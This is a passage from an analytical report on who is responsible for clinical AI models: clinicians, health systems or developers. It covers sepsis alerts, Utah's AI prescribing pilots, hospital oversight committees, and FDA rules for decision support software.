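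The trial was small, and planted errors may be more persuasive than natural ones. But it tested the remedy people usually propose, and the problem persisted. Language models may be an especially hard case, because they write well even when they are wrong. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent output can leave out critical alternatives or "convey unjustified certainty". Some of the health professionals interviewed in Jordan also worried about confident errors.

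Experienced clinicians are better at catching an AI system's errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggested grade was correct, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists got about 80% right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got 20% right and the very experienced ones 46%. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch errors is therefore relying most on its senior staff, who usually aren't on the ward at night.

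These are all examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Clinicians also make the opposite mistake. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, then a leading language model. The physicians with access scored 76% on difficult cases and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the second group, so physicians who could consult it got little of the benefit. Models have improved a great deal since then, so overriding good advice may now harm patients more than that trial suggests. Simply requiring doctors to be more sceptical would make this mistake more common.

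### Where clinicians did correct the model

The best evidence for the boards' side comes from a two-year study of a sepsis model in use at five hospitals, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams et al., 2022). Physicians and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the model's alerts and confirmed only 38% of those, so they plainly weren't confirming alerts automatically. Septic patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner than those whose alerts clinicians dismissed, confirmed later or never addressed.

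The comparison was observational, so some of the difference may reflect which patients looked obviously ill. The study also doesn't show that every rejection was right. But most sepsis alerts are false, so a clinician who rejects most of them is doing roughly what one would want.

Clinicians probably do so much better here than in the experiments partly because they can check a sepsis alert. A doctor can examine the patient, repeat the blood pressure and order a lactate, whereas a participant in an online study has only the information on the page. The duty to the individual patient seems reasonable when clinicians can check what an alert points to, but much less reasonable when a score predicts next year's medical need, which they can't check. This may be why doctors corrected so little of the care-management score's bias.

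### Time and the number of alerts

The time staff spend checking alerts depends mostly on how many false alarms come with each true one. If each alert in the invented hospital takes five minutes to check, staff spend a little over ten hours on 125 alerts and find 30 septic patients, or about 20 minutes per patient, which is a good use of their time. But when Tuttle and colleagues assessed Epic's model hour by hour, they found about 24 false alerts for every true one. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend more than two hours finding each true one.

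Clinicians start to click past the messages instead of spending the two hours. This habit is known as alert fatigue. Most of the research is on simpler software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies when they prescribe. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed this research in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in a visit.

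A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are careless. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues found that clinicians had overridden about half of some 157,000 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. An override can therefore be a doctor correcting the software or a tired doctor ignoring it, and a hospital that only counts overrides can't tell which. Clinicians also don't control how many alerts they get, because other people chose the model, the threshold and the rules for muting.

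Software that interrupts clinicians less can do better. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a language model that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and flags concerns on a traffic-light display, with red for those it rates as serious. Clinicians kept the final say. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Both organisations had an interest in the result, but it suggests that clinicians will act on software's advice in ordinary practice when it arrives in a manageable form.

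### Rejecting one score and changing the model

Clinicians are almost always formally free to reject an output, but in practice the software can pressure them to accept it. At the Arkansas health system that preselects the lactate order, clinicians who decline it go against a stated protocol. The Federation asks doctors for a written reason whether they accept or reject an output, but rejecting a correct alert is much harder to explain than accepting a false one and ordering an unnecessary blood test. Malpractice law adds other pressures.

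More seriously, this freedom covers only one patient at a time. A doctor at Harris Health who distrusted the sepsis alert could dismiss it, but she could not raise the threshold or retrain the model, and the software would still send the next alert. A primary care doctor could enrol one more sick patient in the care-management programme but could not make the score predict illness instead of cost.

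Neither doctor would be likely to spot the pattern, either. A physician might see five septic patients a month at a hospital where the model's sensitivity drops from 60% to 40%. To detect the change reliably by the usual statistical standards, she would need about 95 septic patients before the drop and 95 after it. That would take more than three years, and she would have to keep count of the patients the model missed. Sherman raises the same problem when he asks whether a tool performs equally well across the patients a professional serves, "and who would notice if it did not".

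The Federation acknowledges this dependence by asking hospitals for performance reports. Clinicians in the Jordanian interviews also said they would trust a model only if it had been validated locally, which no single doctor can do between patients. It seems fair to hold a physician responsible for how she responds to a score, provided the hospital limits alerts to a number she can check. Holding her responsible for the model's accuracy would mean disciplining her for something she can't measure or change.

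### Prescribing with less and less review

Some newer systems act before a clinician has looked at the case. Sherman describes an AI agent, cleared by federal regulators in December 2025, that adjusts insulin doses and orders laboratory tests between visits, within limits a clinician has set. He writes that "the existing analysis starts to strain" with such tools, because a board has authority over the professional but may not have authority over the software. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) set up a working group on regulating AI, particularly tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. The group's report is due in April 2027. Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence.

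Utah has gone furthest in the other direction. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a year so companies can test products. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

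In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the programme was "operating safely at the standard of care". That answer was reasonable in April, but it relied on a review that the pilot was designed to phase out. The letter's other safeguards, such as a ban on controlled substances and automatic referral of complicated cases to a physician, would remain after physicians stopped reviewing every renewal.

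On October 5, 2026, a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the software chooses only from a set of approved treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For about the next 500, a physician reviews decisions after the prescriptions are issued. From then on, physicians check only a sample.

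Published accounts disagree on how the prescriptions are checked. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's own post, reports that two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions and that the final stage samples 10% of prescriptions a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician at the start and weekly checks at the end. The company says the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, respectively, so the sampling stage could not begin before the end of December 2026.

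To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Experiments on automation bias suggest that the agreement figure may be inflated, because a physician who sees the software's prescription first is more likely to agree with it than one who examines the photographs and prescribes before seeing it. The safety condition is also weaker than it sounds. If the treatment seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no such harm among the first 100.

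Sampling then leaves most errors unseen by design. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong. A random 10% sample has a 59% chance of containing none of them. Physicians will also review every case that involves a side effect or that the software escalates. This helps catch some errors, but not when the software mistakes a rash for acne and never escalates the case, at least until the patient complains.

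Even so, the pilot is not reckless, because the treatments are mild, patients can message a physician at any time, and Utah has long waits and too few clinicians. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he would rather dermatologists spent their time on melanoma than on basic acne. Reviewing every prescription would use up much of the time the software is supposed to save. But Sara Gerke, a law professor who advised the Federation on its 2024 statement, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the software may count as a medical device.

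The state holds both the physicians and the company responsible. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. The company's terms of use may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the software's output, including prescriptions no physician has read.

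## The view that the health system is responsible

People who hold the health system responsible start from its control over the model. Clinicians can reject a single alert, but only the health system can change the alert threshold or switch the model off. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, a 2022 account of how UW Health in Wisconsin manages its models, states that accountability for deploying AI safely "ultimately falls onto the health system".

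The health system can also best observe how a model behaves. It holds the scores, treatments and outcomes of all its patients, including septic patients whose scores never reached the alert threshold. Its staff know when the laboratory changes a code or the emergency department opens a new unit. The health system also chooses the threshold, who receives the alerts and the rules for muting them.

Patients can't easily do this checking for the hospital. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) points out that patients and relatives are typically among the first to notice harm. A daughter can see that her father has fallen or received the wrong tablets, but she can't see that a model gave him a low score, and she probably doesn't know the hospital runs one. If the hospital doesn't check, this kind of error may never be found.

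Finally, a model can't affect patients until a health system switches it on. Ngwu argues that a vendor may supply documentation and updates, but the institution remains responsible for authorising local use and should keep its own record of the version it runs. Hospitals already have similar duties for infusion pumps, which they don't build but must keep track of, maintain and take off the ward when faulty. They have similar duties even for a model they can't repair, such as version 1 of Epic's, because they can still measure its performance and turn it off.

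### From request to retirement

Health systems that take responsibility for their clinical AI models usually give the job to a stewardship committee. In *Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Lin, Parrish and colleagues (2025) recommend that such oversight run from registration through independent review to continuous monitoring. Under that recommendation, if the head nurse of a surgical ward requested a model to predict which patients will deteriorate overnight, the committee would continue to monitor it after the ward began using it.

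The committee needs a searchable inventory of every clinical model in the health system before her request arrives. Each entry gives the model's purpose, version and intended users, and names the person accountable for it. Staff have to register new tools, because an update to software the hospital already owns can add a model unnoticed. The committee might find in the inventory that another ward already runs a deterioration score, which would save everyone some work.

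The head nurse then fills in an intake form, stating which patients the model will score, who will get the alerts and what that person will do about an alert at three in the morning. At Bryan Health in Nebraska, according to Joyce and colleagues, a workgroup first decides whether a proposal needs a full review. Five smaller groups cover clinical care, information technology and security, law, quality, and data analytics. Each has its own 12 questions, and the workgroup combines the answers into one risk profile.

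The committee also assigns the model to a risk tier, based on how badly an error could hurt a patient and how likely such an error is. User feedback and an occasional check may be enough for software that sorts routine appointment requests. The deterioration model belongs in a high tier because a patient it misses could die.

The next step is the evidence review, for which the ward's team gathers the developer's accuracy figures, the results of local validation, results for different groups of patients and an estimate of the number of alerts. The head nurse asked for the model, so she has good reason to be optimistic about it. Joyce and colleagues would have a separate governance team examine the evidence, ideally one that shares no members with the team that wants the tool.

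If the evidence looks good, the model runs in silent mode, which can expose faults that don't appear in old records. *DEPLOYR*, which describes Stanford's software for running models inside its record system, reports on 12 models that researchers there tested silently. The models' accuracy on live patients differed from estimates based on past data.

The committee can now approve the model in writing. It specifies the patients covered, the uses ruled out, the model version and threshold, what staff will monitor, and what result would make them pause the model. It also names the operational owner. Joyce and colleagues describe two roles, a "business owner" who understands the ward's work and a "technology owner" who understands the tool. A hospital needs a technology owner even for software it buys, and some hospitals give that role to someone in the IT department. The committee still has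 to decide which owner can switch the model off at night.

After that, the owner reports back on a schedule, and sooner if the developer issues a new version, the data feed changes or the results cross a preset limit. If the owner is a head nurse who takes another job, someone else has to take over responsibility for the model. The committee retires the model when it's no longer worth keeping, and gives the ward another way to find deteriorating patients, since the night staff may have come to depend on the alerts.

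### ABCDS Oversight and FURM

Duke Health's committee is called ABCDS Oversight, short for Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the committee began adding models to its portfolio in January 2021 and was managing 52 by the following year.

Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists 14 members. The medical school's vice dean for data science and the health system's chief health information officer co-chair the committee. The other members include physicians, biostatisticians, senior nurses, regulatory specialists, a lawyer and the director of the research ethics board. Subcommittees handle regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. None of the members serves as a patient representative, although Ngwu recommends including patients' perspectives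 when a tool's effects on them warrant it.

The committee has power over which models reach patients. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* describes a group that reviews, approves and manages models for as long as they are in use. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes the committee's checkpoints, which divide a model's life into four phases. A team develops the model and tests it on past records, runs it silently, evaluates its effect in limited use, and only then deploys it generally.

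Duke also tracks incidents involving AI in the system its staff use to report falls and medication errors. A report can include a flag that an AI tool may have been involved. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team then join the usual investigation, along with the tool's clinical owner and model owner, who must carry out the remedy. Dashboards show leaders how often each tool causes problems and how serious they are.

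It's harder to tell how often Duke rejects a tool. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs ABCDS Oversight, said in Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care* that if a tool creates more risk than benefit, "we do not move forward". Her statement describes a policy but doesn't show how often Duke applies it. Eric Poon, the committee's co-chair, sounded more relaxed in his comments to Wicklund (2025) for *How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance*. Duke was then investing in roughly 80 AI products, and Poon said, "We don't ask for a mountain of evidence up front." He wanted to "fail often and fail fast". That approach can work if the committee withdraws failed tools as quickly as it approves them, and a published list of withdrawals would be the best evidence that it does.

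In its 2022 account, UW Health reports that it deployed ten models, retired two and decided not to deploy one.

Stanford Health Care uses an assessment called FURM, for fair, useful and reliable models. According to *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, the assessment covers first what a tool is for and why, then how it would fit into staff's work, and finally what impact it would have. A go or no-go decision follows. Stanford's data science team carries out an ethical review, projects the finances and simulates how useful the tool would be with the staff available. If a model correctly finds 20 patients a day who need a specialist's visit but the specialists can make only six, the hospital gets the benefit of six visits, and a more accurate model would add little.

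In 2024 the Stanford team reported that two of the six tools it had assessed had moved on to planning and implementation. That looks much stricter than UW Health's record, but the other four may have been waiting, or may have lacked money or a sponsor. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework*, which proposes a numerical test, objects that FURM sets no specific performance standard for models. Without one, a committee can consider circumstances that a fixed standard would ignore, but it can also persuade itself to accept a weak model that an important department wants.

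### What Duke and San Diego achieved

Sepsis Watch, the model Duke built for its own emergency department, shows how much work local ownership can take. A team from several disciplines began designing the workflow in 2016, and the hospital switched the model on in November 2018. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the system was available 99.34% of the time during the six-month pilot, which means it was down for about 29 hours. On an average day, 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk.

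If the rapid response nurse made one phone call for each high-risk patient, seven patients a day would mean nearly 1,300 calls in six months. The nurses also had to follow the patients on the treatment list. The software doesn't include this work, or the case reviews and silent run before launch, so a hospital that copied only the model would be missing most of Sepsis Watch.

It is less clear whether patients benefited. *Exploring the Potentials* attributes better compliance with recommended treatment to Sepsis Watch, but the percentages it cites (62% of patients with timely antibiotics and 90% with timely blood cultures) date from before the launch. As of January 2024, Boussina and colleagues knew of no published results on whether Duke's patients did better.

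Their own study of UC San Diego's model, COMPOSER, did measure outcomes. COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours and marks a case as indeterminate when the patient's data differ too much from its training data. The researchers compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the health system switched on the alert with 1,152 from the 145 days after. All the patients visited the health system's two emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023.

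Sepsis deaths vary with the season and with how ill patients are when they arrive, so simply comparing the two periods could mislead. The researchers used data from the earlier period to forecast statistically what would have happened without the alert, then compared the forecast with what did happen.

| Outcome | Before the alert | Forecast without the alert | Observed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
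| Septic patients who died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Compliance with the recommended set of early treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Average change in organ failure score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.56 |

Mortality was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast, a relative fall of 17%. The researchers equate this to 22 more survivors in five months. The 95% confidence interval is 0.3 to 3.5 points, or about 3 to 40 more survivors.

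Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the estimated benefit, come from a rise in mortality that the researchers forecast but that didn't happen. The forecast may be right, since the alert period ran from December to April and infections are worse in winter. But the earlier period included much of the Covid-19 pandemic, so it is a questionable basis for predicting mortality in an ordinary winter.

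The alert may also have changed which patients counted as septic. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the alert and 7.9 after. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether clinicians suspect an infection and start testing and treating for it. If the alert led them to do this in milder cases, those patients would be counted too, and the death rate would fall even if no more lives were saved. The typical organ failure score and lactate level at onset were the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

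Mortality fell significantly at the "safety net" hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients, but not at the highly specialised one. Compliance with recommended treatment rose at both. Mortality results may have differed because the specialised hospital was already catching the patients whom an earlier alert could save, though the study can't show this.

Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months, because both departments got the alert. They knew of no other improvement campaign at the time, but a new alert can make staff more attentive to sepsis for a while, regardless of how good the model is. They also didn't examine patients without sepsis who may have received unnecessary antibiotics. A health system can run a better test because it decides when each department starts using the model. San Diego could have chosen one department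 at random to start several months before the other, which would have provided a comparison from the same season, though two sites are too few for a conclusive result.

The study is still better evidence than most hospitals have about their alerts. The workload was modest: COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and nurses closed only 6% of them without responding. Owning the model also let San Diego keep changing it. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that, when a score is uncertain, uses a language model to evaluate 19 conditions, including several that resemble sepsis.

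### What outside bodies require

Duke and San Diego took on most of this work voluntarily. The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits most American hospitals, has begun to tell other hospitals what it expects. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and others, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance asks hospitals to set up formal governance, protect data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, report safety events confidentially and train staff. According to Joyce and colleagues, it counts near misses and declines in a model's performance as safety events. A hospital that follows the guidance would therefore investigate a failing sepsis model before anyone could show that it had harmed a patient.

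However, a hospital can keep its accreditation without following the guidance. The two organisations also announced more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. CHAI material circulated by CHCANYS, the association of New York's community health centres, covers the basics: appoint an AI lead, form a committee, create an intake process and decide who can override a tool. In March 2026, six months after the guidance came out, Joyce and colleagues still found "no widely adopted organizational practices and procedures" for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. Voluntary certification is likely to attract the hospitals that already do this work. Joyce and colleagues suggest using Medicare's quality measures as an incentive, which would reach many more hospitals.

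Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. Under a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, these organisations must make "reasonable efforts" to identify decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This part of the rule took effect in May 2025. In 2026, Joyce and colleagues listed the department's non-discrimination protections among those that hospital AI governance should follow.

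What counts as reasonable depends on the hospital. The department said it could consider an organisation's size and resources, whether the organisation used the tool as the developer intended and had a process for evaluating tools, and what the developer had disclosed. A stewardship committee with an inventory would meet much of this duty. Because many clinical models use age or sex, much of the inventory would need attention.

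The rule has a gap, though. A hospital searching its inventory for tools that use race would have passed over the care-management score that underestimated Black patients' needs, because race was not one of its inputs. The score's fault was that it predicted cost. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the score, but the hospital would first have had to suspect a problem.

### Approving models and following them up

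Critics often complain that stewardship committees put most of their effort into approving models and little into what happens after approval. Published guidance has a similar imbalance. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of 25 frameworks for implementing clinical AI, of which 84% covered planning and only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

Hospital practice, like the frameworks, shows signs of weak oversight after deployment. Bryan Health had five sets of 12 questions for new tools, yet in March 2026 it was still working out its criteria for overseeing tools already in use. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that most American hospitals use predictive models, but only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias. *AEGIS* criticises even Duke, describing its ABCDS monitoring as periodic human review with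 no stated method for detecting drift. The paper proposes an automated alternative, so stressing this weakness helps its case, and Duke's committee has since gained another source of information in its safety dashboards.

Michigan Medicine is the most worrying example. It apparently kept version 1 of Epic's model on for years after its own researchers criticized the model, which a lack of information can't explain.

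New models get more attention than old ones because a new model has a sponsor who wants an answer by next month, whereas nobody presses for a meeting about an old one that is slowly getting worse. The workload also grows as models accumulate. A committee that reviewed each of Duke's 52 models every quarter would have to do 208 reviews a year, or four a week, in addition to assessing new models, and most committee members have other jobs.

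One remedy is to move the routine work to the owners. NYU Langone Health in New York used to review its electronic alerts, most of them simpler than AI models, only when someone thought to do it. *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* describes how the hospital moved its list of alerts from a spreadsheet to a system that sends each operational owner a message with a link to data on how often the alert fires. The owner records a review, and the committee can see who hasn't done one. The design is sensible, but the hospital was only beginning to use the system this way, so the paper doesn't yet show whether it works.

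A committee could go further and let every approval expire after a year unless the owner renews it with current figures. Someone at Michigan would then have had to decide to keep version 1 and defend that decision in light of the hospital's own study. A useful model could be switched off because someone missed a deadline, so the committee would need to send warnings and have a substitute ready.

### When a committee decides, who answers?

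A committee can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If 14 people approve a model and it later misses a dying patient, each can truthfully say the decision was collective. The clinicians were following a tool the committee had approved, the committee relied on evidence from the ward, and the ward relied on evidence from the developer. In 2024 the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy listed "clear lines of accountability" among the benefits of a good governance system. Two years later, Joyce and colleagues wrote that clear accountability for each tool "is often lacking in practice".

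A health system can name an owner for each model, as Duke does, but the owner also needs authority over it. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a programme that put AI into three areas of care at a large hospital in Hebei, China. The hospital suspended the AI in one area until it had settled who had authority over updates. The suspension must have annoyed the people who relied on the tool, but it was better than discovering after a bad update that this was unsettled. The small-town hospital in the first section had not settled it either, but kept its model running.

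An owner also needs information and time. A head nurse named in the inventory as the model's owner, but with no analyst and no regular report, can't know that the model has got worse any more than the doctor at the bedside can. She should be responsible for reading the figures she gets, acting when they cross the agreed limit and raising the alarm when they stop coming. The executives who approved the model without giving her an analyst should be responsible for that decision.

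## The view that the developer is responsible

People who hold the developer responsible start from its power to repair the model. A head nurse with an analyst and a monthly report can discover that a model misses more patients than it used to, but if her hospital bought the model, she usually can't repair it. For instance, any hospital could switch off version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, but Epic had to write the replacement.

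A developer's repair can also reach every customer. When the company behind the care-management score tried a better target, most of the bias disappeared across its national data. A hospital that found the fault could have changed how it enrolled its own patients, but every other customer would have kept using the same score.

The developer also already knows things that a hospital has to work out. A hospital analyst may find that alerts arrive too late to be useful but not know why. Epic knew that it had trained version 1 on billed cases and used antibiotic orders as an input.

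A developer could also detect a problem sooner by pooling results from many hospitals. A single physician would need years to notice a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 40%. A developer that received results from 100 hospitals, each with 20 septic patients a month, would have the 95 new cases it needed in a day and a half, and could catch a bad update before most hospitals' committees next met.

This advantage shrinks when the fault is local. If sensitivity falls to 40% at one of the 100 hospitals and stays at 60% at the rest, the pooled figure drops only to 59.8%. To find the fault, the developer would have to examine each hospital separately, with no more patients to count than the hospital itself has. It would also need to know which patients turned out to have sepsis, and the hospital holds that information.

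Finally, the developer earns money from the model at every site, so it can do testing once that hospitals would otherwise each repeat. If each of the 731 hospitals using version 2 of Epic's model had an analyst test it one day a month, the work would occupy about 35 full-time analysts. Some of that testing has to be local, but hospitals don't each need to discover that a model relies on antibiotic orders.

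The profit argument is a reason to make developers pay for monitoring, but not to trust them to do it unsupervised. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and the vendors earn part of their fee from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare officials sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI hadn't. These tools help decide on payment and don't predict illness, but officials learned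 of the problems because someone other than the vendors tracked the results.

### What a developer can say in reply

Hospitals have obvious reasons to want developers to monitor the models. Developers can answer that much of a model's behaviour is outside their control. A hospital can make a sound model ineffective by muting its alerts. At the small-town hospital, the developer could not have known that the laboratory had changed a code.

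The developer can also be hard to identify, as at Mass General Brigham, which retrained Epic's design. Duke and UC San Diego built their own models, so holding the developer responsible there means holding the health system responsible. The argument works best for a finished product that a company sells in the same form to every customer, like version 1 of Epic's sepsis model or the care-management score.

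American regulators can impose duties on a developer in two main ways. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can treat its software as a medical device, and the federal office that certifies health record systems can make it disclose facts about its models.

### When software counts as a medical device

Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is in principle a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempted some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which products qualify for the exemption. A product must meet all four criteria below. The right-hand column applies them to an alert that looks for sepsis in ordinary record data.

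| To be exempt, the software must | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments and sensors | Passes |
| Display, analyse or print medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines | Passes |
| Support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis or instruction |
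| Let the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

The first two criteria concern the data. A potassium result in the record is medical information, but a glucose sensor's continuous readings are a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern remains a device. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. A blood pressure reading taken at a clinic visit falls on the exempt side, but software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings is a device, even if it takes those readings from the patient's record.

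The third and fourth concern the clinician. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. The clinician also needs enough time to use this information.

An exempt product might use the record of a patient with kidney failure to list treatment options from a clinical guideline. It identifies the guideline, shows how the patient matches its criteria and points out any missing data, and the doctor has time to read this and disagree. A product for a decision that isn't urgent can still be regulated if its developer doesn't explain it well enough. Another of the FDA's examples suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and it remains a device because its developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the training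 data or the variables that influenced the advice.

### Where a sepsis alert stands

The FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing its 2022 version, and lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) says the new guidance lets companies sell more products without FDA review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no "fundamental deregulatory shift".

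Both descriptions fit parts of the text. Software that gives a single recommendation ordinarily fails the third criterion because it steers the clinician to one answer. The main concession is that the FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. Under this policy, for example, a company could sell a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But the FDA would regulate the same program if it predicted a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours.

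The FDA's treatment of urgent predictions caused more confusion. A law-firm analysis in the National Law Review noted that the agency had removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion. At least one such passage remained, perhaps by mistake. A reader could have concluded that the agency meant to stop regulating urgent alerts.

The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 and deleted the leftover wording as a "minor correction". But according to the text transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software for a critical, time-sensitive decision still fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The new concession doesn't cover such software, since it applies only to products that meet the other criteria.

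The guidance also lists, among its examples of devices, software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a health professional. The FDA says this fails criterion three or four. A developer might try to get round criterion three by rewording the alert to list sepsis, pneumonia and dehydration as possibilities, but the alert would still be urgent. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* rightly warns companies to expect device oversight of time-critical directives.

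The FDA therefore considers a sepsis alert a medical device. Its guidance isn't binding, and a company could dispute its reading of the statute. The FDA also may not have reviewed every alert now in use. Duke's team wanted Sepsis Watch to count as decision support, but a team with a new sepsis alert would find that much harder to argue today.

The care-management score, by contrast, would probably qualify for exemption if its developer explained it well, because it used ordinary records to predict the next year's needs and nobody had to act within the hour. Yet it did harm on a scale that few sepsis alerts could match. The fourth criterion is based on the assumption that a clinician with enough time and information will catch bad advice, but primary care doctors had plenty of time and still corrected very little of the score's bias.

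### What device status requires after the sale

If a device manufacturer learns that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it must tell the FDA, generally within 30 days. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death involving a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer.

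These rules work well for an infusion pump that delivers ten times the intended dose, but badly for a prediction model, which misses some patients even when it performs normally. At the invented hospital with 50 septic patients, a model with the 60% sensitivity its developer promised misses 20 of them. If the sensitivity falls to 40%, it misses 30. The ten extra patients look just like the other 20, and a doctor who treats one of them sees sepsis that came on quickly, with no sign that software was involved. Nobody files a report, so the developer can truthfully say that it has received no complaints.

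The FDA recognises this type of error in its guidance, which describes automation bias as including errors of omission, when a clinician fails to act because no prompt arrived. But these errors will be reported only if someone calculates how many septic patients the model missed and compares the result with an earlier figure. Without that calculation, a reporting system will mostly collect complaints about software that crashes or sends too many alerts, so a low number of reports is poor evidence that a model is safe.

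Recalls depend on the same information. They include corrections as well as returns, and for software a correction is usually a patch or a notice to customers. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. The FDA can order one, but only if it learns that a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

Recall counts are hard to interpret for the same reason. A company that checks its models every month will find more faults, and may recall more products, than a company that never looks. The counts also depend on how companies describe their changes. A manufacturer that replaces a poor model, as Epic did, could describe the new version as a correction, which might count as a recall, or as an improvement, which wouldn't. With a recall notice, the organisations that kept using version 1 would at least have known that the developer thought there was something to fix.

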